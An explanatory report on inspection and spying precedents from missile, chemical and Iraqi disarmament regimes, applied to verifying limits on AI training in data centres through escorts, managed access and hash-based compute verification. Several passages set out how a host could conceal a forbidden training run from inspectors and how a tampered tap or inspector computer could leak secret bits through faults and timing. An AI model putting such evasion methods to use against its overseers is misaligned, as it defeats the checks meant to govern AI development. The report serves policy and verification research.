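Escorts controlled most of the rest. The American escort teams included Russian speakers and counterintelligence officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. Lajoie told reporters in Utah that the escorts would accompany the Soviets "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". All the plant's employees, including senior managers, were trained in the treaty and security precautions before the inspectors arrived.

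Escorts also controlled what inspectors did off duty. The inspection protocol let resident inspectors travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, but only for leisure and with the escorts' permission. Phyllis Sanders, the American team's nurse at Votkinsk, wrote in a 1992 letter published by FAS that thirty people lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a full day ahead to leave. She wrote that the Soviets refused about as often as they agreed, and that on outings the Americans had to stay with their escorts and keep to the activity they had named.

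The Soviets in Utah had a busier social life. Service clubs and businesses invited them to speak, their team chief chose which invitations to accept, and American staff drove them there and stayed with them. The hosts did not allow visits to private homes. Even so, in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, Lifflander (2012) recalls friendships and marriages between inspectors and host staff. An intelligence service could use such a relationship to recruit someone, and the escorts were presumably the most exposed because they spent the most time with the inspectors.

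Each host built the inspectors' permanent housing, and the inspecting party paid for it. The Soviets chose a site in West Jordan, eight miles from the Magna plant. The American government planned flats there for 30 people, with a swimming pool and a tennis court, for $1.6 million. The Americans got three dormitories and an office building beside the Votkinsk plant. They also gave Hughes a $1.8 million contract to supply up to 23 of their 30 inspectors.

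Almost every right in the INF Treaty was mutual, so each government had to consider its own inspectors when it restricted the other's. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes this as a complication, because events at one plant affected the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to see it for themselves.

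Apart from the dispute over the X-ray scanner, the system became routine. Americans continued monitoring Votkinsk under START I after the INF inspections ended in 2001. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which took over the American inspections, Russia's right to monitor another plant in Utah lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States reported that it had stopped making the missile assembled there.

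A host can evidently keep a foreign team at its gate for years without showing it the work inside. But monitoring the gate was enough for the INF Treaty only because a missile is large and has to leave the factory to be used. A forbidden AI training run happens entirely inside the building, and the developer can send the finished model out over a network.

### Covering what inspectors don't need to see

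Inspectors went inside missile bases on their short visits, so the hosts covered some of the equipment. In July 1988 the Soviets hung butcher paper over the instruments in their launch control centres, and the Americans put tarpaulins over their computer consoles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors*. The covers did not hinder the inspectors, who could count missiles without seeing a console.

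Limits on warheads were harder to verify because inspectors had to count secret objects. A long-range missile can carry several warheads, each inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. The cones' exact shape and arrangement on the missile are secret. Under START I and its successor, New START, the inspecting party picked a missile at the base. The host's staff exposed its front end, covered the cones and then let the inspectors in to count them. If the host said a covered object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it for radiation.

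If the host declares four warheads and the inspectors see four covered cones, the covers have hidden the design but not the number. But a bulky cover could hide two small warheads, so the START rules banned covers that interfered with the count. In 2005 the US State Department complained that some Russian covers did. According to Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, many analysts in both countries still wanted to keep parts of the START monitoring system in a new treaty. New START left the inspectors' movements to the escorts' discretion, according to the treaty annex published by NTI, an American research organisation.

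### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons inspectors may have to enter much more varied places. A member state that suspects another of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection, which may go to any site in the suspected state, whether or not that state has declared it. The host has to let the team in but can negotiate what it sees. This is called managed access. Among the measures that the host may take, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, are:

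- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- logging off computers and turning off devices that display data;
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals that the convention lists;
- letting the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms to enter, instead of seeing them all;
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of the site.

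In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it withholds from the inspectors is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might pull back part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The doorway wording is almost identical to a passage in the INF protocol. The host can restrict access to protect national security but not to conceal a violation.

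Other rules protect the host. No citizen of the accusing state or the accused state can be on the inspection team. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods and not keep any material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Inspecting randomly chosen rooms can reveal a good deal while leaving most of a site unseen. If inspectors pick ten of a site's 40 rooms at random, they have only a 25 per cent chance of entering the one room used for forbidden work. If the work takes up four rooms, the chance of entering at least one rises to 70 per cent. The host has to prepare every room for a possible visit, because it doesn't know which ones the inspectors will pick.

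Timing would be the weakest part for AI. The host may learn which site the team wants to see only 12 hours before the team lands, but it has up to 108 hours after the landing to grant access, which gives it as much as five days to prepare. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits, search departing vehicles other than private cars, and take samples of air and soil from just outside. They can't search people. Five days may not be enough to remove every trace of a substance from a chemical plant's pipes and ground, but data centre staff could save the state of a training run, stop it and delete the records from the machines in much less time.

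Nobody knows how managed access would work in a real challenge inspection, because no state appears to have requested one. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, found no requests in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first five years, even though the United States had accused Iran of violations. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". Member states have repeatedly told the OPCW's staff to stay ready for a challenge inspection, according to OPCW (2023), and the organisation completed a trial in the United States in 2001. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. As the next step, it called for an independent OPCW finding on who was responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security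 & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

The convention's text is therefore good evidence of what governments would agree to on paper, but much weaker evidence of whether a suspicious government would be satisfied with what it was shown in place of full access.

### When the computers are what the inspectors came to see

Inspectors at missile bases and chemical plants could learn what they needed from a missile's length or a sample from a tank, so a host could switch off every computer screen and still show that it was complying. In a data centre, the agreement limits the computers themselves. If the host covered them, inspectors could still count them, much as they could count covered warheads, but would learn nothing about what the computers were doing.

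This makes the host's duty to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way much more important. A host can easily prove that a covered crate does not contain a missile by weighing it, but it is hard to prove that a computer with its screen off is not training a forbidden model, because a training run has no weight or shape of its own. The most direct evidence is in the code, the model weights and the records of what the machines have done, which the host most wants to protect.

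Mutual restrictions would weaken verification further. If the United States insisted that Chinese inspectors see only logged-off machines, China would surely insist on the same for American inspectors, and neither government would learn what the other's chips were computing.

### An example visit to a data centre

Suppose two countries have agreed to stop training new frontier models. The host has declared a data centre with 50,000 chips, eight to a server, and says the chips only run existing models for customers. The rival sends ten inspectors for 24 hours, the usual maximum for a short INF visit, and the host takes every precaution that the older treaties would have allowed.

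| Stage | What the host shows | What it covers or refuses | What this could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Delivery records and departing lorries | Searches of staff and their cars | Staff removing chips, or drives that hold a forbidden model |
| Power plant | The main electricity meter | Control panels, backup lines and cooling pipes | An undeclared hall with its own supply |
| Server hall | Racks and chip serial numbers | Screens, network cabinets and cable labels | A forbidden training run on declared chips |
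| Control room | A summary of the largest computing jobs | The full job list, alarms and security cameras | A forbidden run that the summary omits or mislabels |
| Staff | Technicians whom the host has chosen | Researchers, full names and work schedules | A project that only the absent staff know about |

The INF rules about size would be of little use at the gate, because a chip or a memory card full of weights fits in a rucksack. Searching every employee would be more intrusive than even the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Inspectors could instead record the chips' serial numbers on one visit and check them on the next. If a chip had disappeared, the host would have to say where it was. The host would reveal little, since it has already declared the number of chips.

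Inspectors could check the declared number of chips at the power plant. A chip like the H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 50,000 should draw about 70 megawatts. If the meter showed 98 megawatts, the extra 28 could power another 20,000 chips. The host could let the inspectors look in from the threshold of any doors they picked on the site, to show that its backup lines didn't feed a secret hall. But the inspectors could not tell from a reading of 70 megawatts whether the chips were training a model or running one for customers.

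In the server hall, inspectors who choose servers at random can pick one used in a forbidden run without recognizing it. A run on 8,000 chips would take up 1,000 of the 6,250 servers, so if the inspectors picked 30, the chance that at least one belonged to the run would be over 99 per cent. But if the host had logged everyone off, the inspectors would only read 30 correct serial numbers.

Inspectors might learn more from the network cabinets. Training a large model usually requires very fast links among thousands of chips, while chips answering customers can work in much smaller groups. The host would want to cover the cabinets, but it could hide only the labels and leave the cables visible. Even then, the links would prove little if the host had legally trained models at the site before the agreement. Governments could instead agree to remove the fast links between groups of servers. Inspectors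 could then check for empty sockets, which an escort could show them without revealing any code. Removing the links would also stop the host from using the site for other large jobs, so it would suit a halt to training better than a limit on the size of training runs.

In the control room, the host could show a list of every job that had used more than, say, 1,000 chips in the past three months. The host's software would produce the list, so the inspectors would need something to compare it with. If the list showed that half the chips had been idle one week, the electricity records should show a drop, and the power company might have its own copy. This comparison would expose a crude lie but not a training run described as customer work. The host could reasonably refuse to show the alarms and live camera feeds.

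The obvious weakness of staff interviews is that the host chooses whom to present. To address this, the host could give the inspectors an anonymous list of everyone who worked a shift in the last month, numbered from 1 to 300, and let them choose ten numbers. The host would not have to hand over its whole staff list, and it could not be sure of keeping a particular technician out of the interviews. Researchers who worked elsewhere would not be on the list.

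On these terms, the rival's inspectors could be fairly confident about how many chips the site had and how much power they drew, but they would know very little about what the chips had done. Escorts and covers could therefore make inspection fairly safe under an agreement that limits the number of chips. Checking limits on training would require the host to release some data or admit instruments, and each concession would give the inspectors another possible route to its secrets.

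### Inspectors from the host's own side

Some American companies have said they will let outsiders see far more than this. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies while they develop new models. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that such an evaluator would have "employee-level access", enough to test whether a model had crossed agreed risk thresholds.

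Someone with an employee's access could presumably log in to the machines and read the records that a host would hide from a rival. But the evaluators answer to the company, which could agree terms with them, sue them if they broke their contracts and, in a serious case, ask the police to act. A host could not take such action against the INF inspectors, because they had immunity.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similarly deep access for private auditors, including to the inner workings of models, the training process and staff. To protect secrets, it suggests showing some information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. It also calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry. It notes that companies already share sensitive information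 with financial auditors and potential buyers on controlled terms. These are useful precedents for domestic auditors, but a foreign government that leaked secrets probably wouldn't face the lawsuit that a potential buyer could expect.

Embedded evaluators would still bring some counterintelligence risk, because each would be another insider whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit. A company would have to vet them as carefully as its own researchers.

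Instead of sending its own people, a rival government might use an outside evaluator, who could look behind the host's covers and report only whether there had been a forbidden run. But the rival would have to trust someone working in the host's country and under its laws. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out any significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and a rival would need more assurance than even the highest provides, because it would also suspect the evaluator.

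China has no matching arrangement either. Zhao said Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but the rules don't give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. He also said that Amodei's essay combines its proposals with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Beijing would probably weigh both, he said.

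Embedded evaluators could be more useful for testing the restrictions. A company could stage visits like the one described above, hide a mock violation in some of them, and ask a team of trusted outsiders to find it under managed access. An evaluator with full access would then check which violations the team had missed and which secrets it had picked up. The results would give governments some measurements of the trade-off before they had to admit a rival, though they would not show how a hostile intelligence service would behave.

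## How often has inspection been used for spying?

Nobody can say how often inspection has been used for spying, because governments that succeed at it keep quiet. The public record covers only a few cases, and the evidence for them varies widely. Before the American and Soviet missile inspections began, officials said they expected both sides to spy. The United States admitted part of what journalists reported about spying through the inspections in Iraq in the 1990s and refused to discuss the rest. Iran has accused international inspectors of helping its enemies but has not proved it.

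### The missile inspections

In January 1988, a few months before the first INF inspections, the Los Angeles Times article *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* quoted an American official who assumed that at Soviet sites "we'll try to see what we shouldn't see", and that the Soviets would do the same. Both governments had decided that the inspections were worth the risk, but neither wanted to draw attention to it because that would have helped conservatives who opposed the treaty.

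Officials and experts expected Soviet inspectors to look for advanced technology, such as stealth aircraft, and efficient factory methods. They expected American inspectors to look for clues to how many missiles the Soviet Union could build and how ready its missiles were to fire. An inspector might notice a power line too heavy for a base's ordinary needs, or a fenced-off building with its own railway track. Analysts could then point satellites at the site and review old photographs of it. A brief glimpse could therefore be much more useful to a government with good satellites than to one without.

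The newspaper also described earlier visits. A Soviet defector said that Soviet officials had toured American aircraft plants with adhesive on the soles of their shoes, which picked up metal filings that revealed the alloys in use. An American official said that when international inspectors went to a chemical depot at Shikhany, in the Soviet Union, their hosts repainted the walls and brushed over the ground so that nobody could take samples.

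Experts disagreed about who would gain more. William Harris of RAND thought each fact would be worth more to the Americans, because they already knew less about the Soviet Union. Others thought the Soviets would gain slightly more if they learned American production techniques. Some of the information came from the treaty's paperwork before anyone visited. American agencies had estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 30 launchers for their shorter-range missiles, but the Soviet declaration listed 82 in service.

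These were predictions, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* states that the inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component. It doesn't describe what any team collected. The backgrounds of the American inspectors fit the claim. Several had served in the military mission in Potsdam, East Germany, whose unstated job was to spy on Soviet forces, according to *Arms Control, With a Heart*, a Truthdig essay by former inspector Scott Ritter. But the agency also needed Russian speakers who could recognise Soviet equipment, and few Americans outside intelligence work had those skills.

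Ritter's essay is a rare first-hand account of the American inspection agency's counterintelligence work. In early 1988 he was a junior Marine officer helping Ed Curran, the FBI agent in charge of that work. They mainly worried that the Soviets would recruit Americans. The agency thought this unlikely on short visits, so Ritter concentrated on the resident inspectors at Votkinsk. He drew up a plan to give everyone posted there random lie detector tests and to rotate counterintelligence officers through the site.

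The secretary of defence approved the plan, but Colonel Douglas Englund, who helped run the monitoring at the plant gates, considered it lunacy. Lajoie settled the argument by taking one lie detector test himself and then quietly ending the programme. Englund kept the counterintelligence officers on condition that he chose them and they worked for him. Ritter wrote this about 30 years later, in a tribute to Englund, and no other account confirms it. Still, it suggests that the inspecting party also takes a risk, because it sends people who know its secrets into the rival's territory. An American AI researcher who spent months at a Chinese data centre would pose the same risk.

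Neither government seems to have published an assessment of what it lost. Ritter describes friendly relations at Votkinsk and doesn't mention the Soviets recruiting any Americans, though he might not have known or been free to say. Perhaps the best evidence is that both governments signed START I in 1991, which provided for more inspections of the same kind. They presumably thought the losses tolerable, but this doesn't show how large the losses were.

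### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq had little choice but to accept, because sanctions would block its oil exports until it complied. The inspectors could go anywhere and could ask governments for intelligence, which they soon needed because Iraq hid much of what it had done and at first denied having had a biological weapons programme.

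UNSCOM relied on experts lent and paid by governments, according to the Arms Control Association. Time reported in January 1999 that France, Britain and Russia had sent intelligence and weapons experts, and that one of the Russians was a senior KGB officer. Inspection teams of up to nearly 100 people passed through an American base in Bahrain for briefings before they entered Iraq and debriefings afterwards. Hans Blix, who then ran the IAEA, later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that he had not thought this a good idea and that his own agency did not use the base.

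In 1995 a senior Iraqi defected and revealed how the government hid its weapons. The security forces that moved them also guarded the president, Saddam Hussein. Ritter, by then an UNSCOM inspector, persuaded Israel to supply radio scanners, and UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and recorded the security forces' coded messages. According to a January 1999 Washington Post article reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying*, the recordings went to Israel, Britain and the United States for decoding. The decoding took too long to help with the inspection under way, but it taught UNSCOM how Iraq hid things.

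The governments that decoded the messages did not always share them. According to Gellman (1999) in the Washington Post, Ekeus complained to the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in September 1996 that UNSCOM had carried out three of these missions without seeing any of the data. In March 1998 the United States took over the whole operation. Pentagon agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and installed automatic listening devices, which sent the messages by satellite to the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. The United States gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy what it considered relevant and withheld the rest.

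When the story broke in January 1999, American officials first called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspections (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Within two days they had confirmed the listening operation. They argued that listening to the units hiding weapons meant also listening to the Iraqi president's bodyguards, because these were the same people using the same radio frequencies. This is a reasonable defence of the collection, since UNSCOM had asked for help, but it doesn't explain why the United States alone decided what UNSCOM could see. UNSCOM had no way to check what Washington was withholding, though American officials once let some of its staff inspect the raw material.

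Accounts from the UN conflicted. Confidants of the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, told the Washington Post that he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped American spying. His spokesman replied the same day that the UN had only rumours (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). Annan had reason to be careful in public, because UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, of which the United States was a permanent member.

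### Antennas hidden in the camera relays

UNSCOM used video cameras to watch more than 300 Iraqi sites, and for three years inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Barton Gellman reported in March 1999 that the technicians who built the relays for UNSCOM were American intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas in them that could pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

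These messages were valuable to American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. One inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in when Iraqi troops rotated. American officials told Gellman they wanted access to Iraqi military messages without depending on a multinational body. They had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control, but thought the stakes were high enough and discovery unlikely enough to justify the risk.

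UNSCOM's managers had little control over the work. Its director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who had designed the relays over how little the engineer told UNSCOM about what he was doing. The US government eventually recalled the colonel. Gellman's sources said that the CIA had told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the antennas so that headquarters staff would not interfere, but had not told Ekeus or his successor, Richard Butler. The deputy did not return Gellman's calls.

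Ekeus said that he didn't believe the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that didn't belong. But according to *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999), Butler said that others had "credibly argued" that someone had added an extra circuit, but that he had not known about it and would not have approved it. The White House insisted that everything it had done supported UNSCOM but refused to say whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed, CBS News reported in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. The State Department and CIA had earlier issued firm denials but declined to repeat them.

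The table sets out how well each claim stands up.

| Reported activity | Did UNSCOM's chairman know? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors recorded security forces' radio messages, 1996–97 | Yes, and approved it | American and UN officials confirmed it |
| American devices took over the recording, 1998 | Yes, but saw only what Washington passed on | American officials confirmed it |
| Antennas in the camera relays picked up army messages, from 1996 | Both chairmen said no | Unnamed officials and documents; Washington would not confirm or deny it |
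| Staff from other countries reported secretly to their own governments | Butler did | Butler said so but named no countries |
| CIA staff on an inspection team may have helped to organise a coup attempt, June 1996 | Unknown | Ritter's claim; he did not prove everything he alleged |

Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that some inspectors had certainly come from intelligence services and performed "a sort of dual function", but that he did not know how often this had happened. He had no reason to exaggerate, though he was speaking a decade later and misdated the scandal by about a year.

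It is also unclear how much the spying harmed Iraq. Officials said that the intercepted security messages were of "scant value" in the American campaign against Saddam Hussein, and one told Time that they helped "only moderately". But the officials were trying to play down a scandal, and they were not talking about the hidden antennas. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* says the January reports claimed that intelligence from UNSCOM's work had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. The officials who spoke to Time accepted that the devices had recorded information that could be used to choose targets.

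### What happened to UNSCOM

Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's inspections before the spying reports appeared. It banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left just before the December air strikes. Russia, France and China already wanted to lift sanctions and replace UNSCOM's searches with less aggressive monitoring. But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies, and other governments could no longer dismiss this as propaganda. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term.

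In March 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, by a vote of 11 to none with four abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)*, 1999). The resolution made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, said that the spying scandal was one reason for the change.

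Blix told Scoblic and Rice, in *Anticipating Inspections*, that he would throw out any inspector he found working for another agency. UNMOVIC would accept intelligence from governments but give them none, and only he and one specialist would see all of it. He also moved the transit base from Bahrain to Cyprus. These rules dealt with the known problems, but they would not have prevented a government from hiding antennas again if its technicians had built UNMOVIC's equipment.

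Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM left. It later emerged that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, with no inspectors present. Blix has wondered why Iraq made so little effort to prove this. According to The Nation's *Blix Not Bombs*, he suggested several possible reasons, including pride and the Iraqis' knowledge that some UNSCOM inspectors had reported to their own governments on military sites. If he was right about the spying, it made Iraq less willing to give inspectors the evidence that would have cleared it.

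Ekeus blamed British ministers for UNSCOM's end. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, he told the inquiry that the Security Council had dissolved arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has often accused the IAEA of helping its enemies, but it has published much weaker evidence than journalists found in the Iraq case. In September 2012 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, told the IAEA's annual conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant in August, and that inspectors had asked to make an unannounced visit the next morning. The timing was his main evidence, but the agency regularly made unannounced visits to Fordow, so it could have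 been a coincidence.

In October 2019 Iran stopped an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspector at the Natanz enrichment plant, saying that a detector at the gate had signalled traces of explosives. Iran briefly prevented her from leaving the country and cancelled her accreditation. The IAEA disputed Iran's account and called her detention unacceptable. Neither side published enough for an outsider to tell who was right.

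The most serious accusation came in June 2025, around the time of the first Israeli attacks. Iranian media published what they said were Israeli documents showing that the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated. No one outside Iran is known to have authenticated the documents. Iran also said that the agency's critical report of the previous month had given Israel a pretext to attack. Grossi replied that the decision to use force was political and that the agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

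The IAEA told its member states in May 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Iran denied wrongdoing. If the agency is right, Iran was spying on the inspectors and could have learned what they suspected and which sites they would ask about.

Inspections can give Iran's adversaries useful information even if no inspector is a spy. The agency's confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists on the day that member states receive them, and they describe how much uranium Iran has and how fast it is enriching it. Inspectors also need to know where enriched uranium is to account for it, and an air force could use the same information to destroy it. In 2026 Iran gave this as a reason for restricting access. The fear is reasonable after the attacks on its nuclear sites, but Israel had other ways to learn about the sites.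 In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse.

### Whose inspectors are easier to misuse?

A rival's own officials will report what they see to their government, so the host can plan for it. The United States and the Soviet Union did so with escorts and searches. According to the Los Angeles Times, Soviet officials "grumbled" that the Americans searched baggage too thoroughly. Each government also knew the other could retaliate against its own inspectors.

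Iraq had none of this protection. It had no inspectors in the United States to retaliate with, and the Security Council had given UNSCOM the right to go anywhere. UNSCOM's multinational character also helped American agencies hide their spying. International bodies are not necessarily easier to misuse, though, since Iran has not proved anything similar against the IAEA. UNSCOM was vulnerable mainly because it borrowed its staff and technology from governments that wanted intelligence on Iraq. An AI inspectorate could easily have the same weakness, since it would probably need American or Chinese experts to build and maintain its instruments.

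If Gellman's sources were right, the relays also show that a host can miss hidden equipment despite ample opportunity to find it. The stations stood outdoors in Iraq, and by Ekeus's account Iraqi technicians often dismantled them. An altered circuit in a chip is much smaller than an antenna and would be easier to miss.

The cases also differed in who was harmed. Any secrets that the missile inspectors collected harmed the host, but the INF Treaty survived because both governments had expected this. In Iraq, the Americans who hid the antennas gained the intelligence. The spying harmed the host, but much of the damage fell on UNSCOM, which was badly weakened, and on governments that wanted inspections to continue. In Iran, accusations of spying have given the government a public reason to restrict access, whether or not they are true.

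The known cases are probably a poor guide to the total number. Gellman reported that some of UNSCOM's technical staff had noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals from the ground when American spy planes flew overhead, but could not trace them. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed coded transmissions, and suggested to Tehran that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters. British intelligence intercepted his message and asked the Americans for an explanation in May 1997, but apparently never got one. The public found out almost two years later, because American officials talked to a reporter.

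## Can an inspector's data request be answered without giving away secrets?

Escorts and covers can protect a data centre while inspectors count its chips, but to find out what the chips computed, the inspecting party needs the host's records. If the host says that a training run stayed within an agreed limit, the run's logs, code and network traffic would show whether this is true. They would also give a rival most of what it might want to steal. The logs would show which experiments the host gave up on, the code would contain its unpublished methods, and the traffic would include copies of the model weights, which developers save at intervals in case a run fails.

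An inspector doesn't need to see the host's records if it can trust the host's answer. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, calls this "structured transparency". The host withholds its weights and data but proves a narrow claim, such as that the model running on a group of chips is one that passed certain safety tests. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the general technique, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right code ran on the right data. That certainty is hard to achieve when each government suspects the other of tampering with the computer.

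### Recording everything and checking a sample

The most detailed public design for answering a rival inspector's data requests without giving away secrets is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026). This working paper, in which Cankaya asks readers to point out mistakes, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that favours an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Nobody has built the whole system.

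Cankaya assumes that the host government is working with all its companies to hide violations, and that the inspecting government is equally determined to steal weights, code and training data. He wants a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months using ordinary parts, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. He doesn't show that the system would meet these goals.

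The design separates recording from checking. Network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers, but send the inspecting party only a hash of it, which is a short string of digits calculated from the data. Changing a single character of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Once the inspecting party has the hashes, the host can't alter its records undetected, a guarantee cryptographers call a commitment. A rival could confirm a guess about the data by hashing the guess, but each hash covers a bundle of traffic, so the rival would have to guess the whole bundle exactly.

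*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that could do the hashing, using processors that check each other because neither side trusts the other's. The device would send a timestamp with each hash. Cankaya's taps send no timestamps because a dishonest tap could hide data in the last digits, so each side records when the hashes arrive instead.

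### One customer's question, step by step

Suppose a customer asks the host's AI service to summarise a contract, and the inspecting party later happens to choose that exchange for checking.

1. The contract enters a group of servers through a monitored cable, and the model's summary leaves through the same cable.
2. The tap divides all the passing traffic into bundles and calculates a hash of each, without separating one customer's messages from another's.
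3. The tap sends the hashes out as light along a glass fibre. The host's equipment turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light, in batches or at random intervals. This removes anything the tap might have hidden in the timing or colour of its signal. A passive splitter gives each side a copy of what leaves.
4. The host calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap had sent anything else.
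5. The host stores the traffic and writes a list of what each bundle contains.
6. Weeks later, the inspecting party picks some hashes at random, including the one that covers the summary, and sends its choice through a link that carries signals only inwards.
7. The host feeds the stored traffic, the weights and the technical settings into at least three separate computers in a guarded room inside the data centre. The host trusts one of them, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. None has a connection to an outside network except the controlled links.
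8. Each computer confirms that the traffic matches the hash. It then runs the same model on the same contract and compares the result with the recorded summary. It also checks that the model is on the approved list and that the customer's request was not a banned use.
9. If the computers agree, the host's equipment sends the result out as new light, and both sides receive a copy.

If a computer finds no violation, the result could be just the list of hashes that the inspecting party chose. If it finds one, the result could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

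| Stage | What the host learns | What the inspecting party learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Every hash that the tap sends | The hashes and when they arrived |
| Choosing samples | Which records the inspecting party picked | Nothing new |
| Recomputation | Whether its own computer finds a match | Nothing until the computers agree |
| Result | The same result as the inspecting party | That the sample passed, or which hashes look suspicious |

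The inspecting party never receives the contract, the summary or the weights. But its computer in the guarded room handles all three, which makes that room the most dangerous place in the design. Cankaya points out that the room could be as small as three server racks, and therefore easier to guard than a whole data centre. But a leak of even a few bits could matter, so the guards could afford almost no mistakes.

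The host also has to keep its traffic for as long as the inspecting party may ask about it, unless it can reproduce the traffic exactly. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would store 126 terabytes of answers a year, plus the customers' questions and other traffic. Cankaya sees old records as an advantage, because new software could find violations that earlier checks missed. The records would also be a valuable target for hackers.

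### Faults that carry messages

The procedure can stop early in three ways. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the host has failed the check. If the recomputation gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the work or its settings, or something may have broken. If the computers disagree with each other, no result is released and both sides investigate.

The inspecting party could extract secret information by programming its computer to disagree with the others whenever a certain digit of an encryption key was 1. It would then learn the digit from whether a result came out. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and suggests agreeing in advance how many faults to tolerate.

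The leak is larger if the inspecting party can tell which check failed. Among 1,000 checks, the position of a single failure can convey about ten bits, as many as Simmons needed to identify a missile silo. Leaking a 32-byte key would take 26 such failures. The host could limit the leak by insisting on one combined result for all 1,000 checks, which would reveal only that at least one had failed.

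Genuine faults would also be a problem. If the inspecting party treated every software bug as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, and if it excused every mismatch, a cheating host could always blame its equipment. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on an investigation procedure in which the host discloses more at each stage. He leaves the details open, but they would matter a great deal to counterintelligence officers, because a rival could cause a dispute on purpose to see more.

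### How many samples are enough?

As in the search for stolen weights, the inspecting party needs few random checks. If a share *p* of the records are false, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. So 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching a host that falsifies 1 per cent of its records, and 3,000 checks have the same chance if it falsifies 0.1 per cent. The total number of records has almost no effect on these figures.

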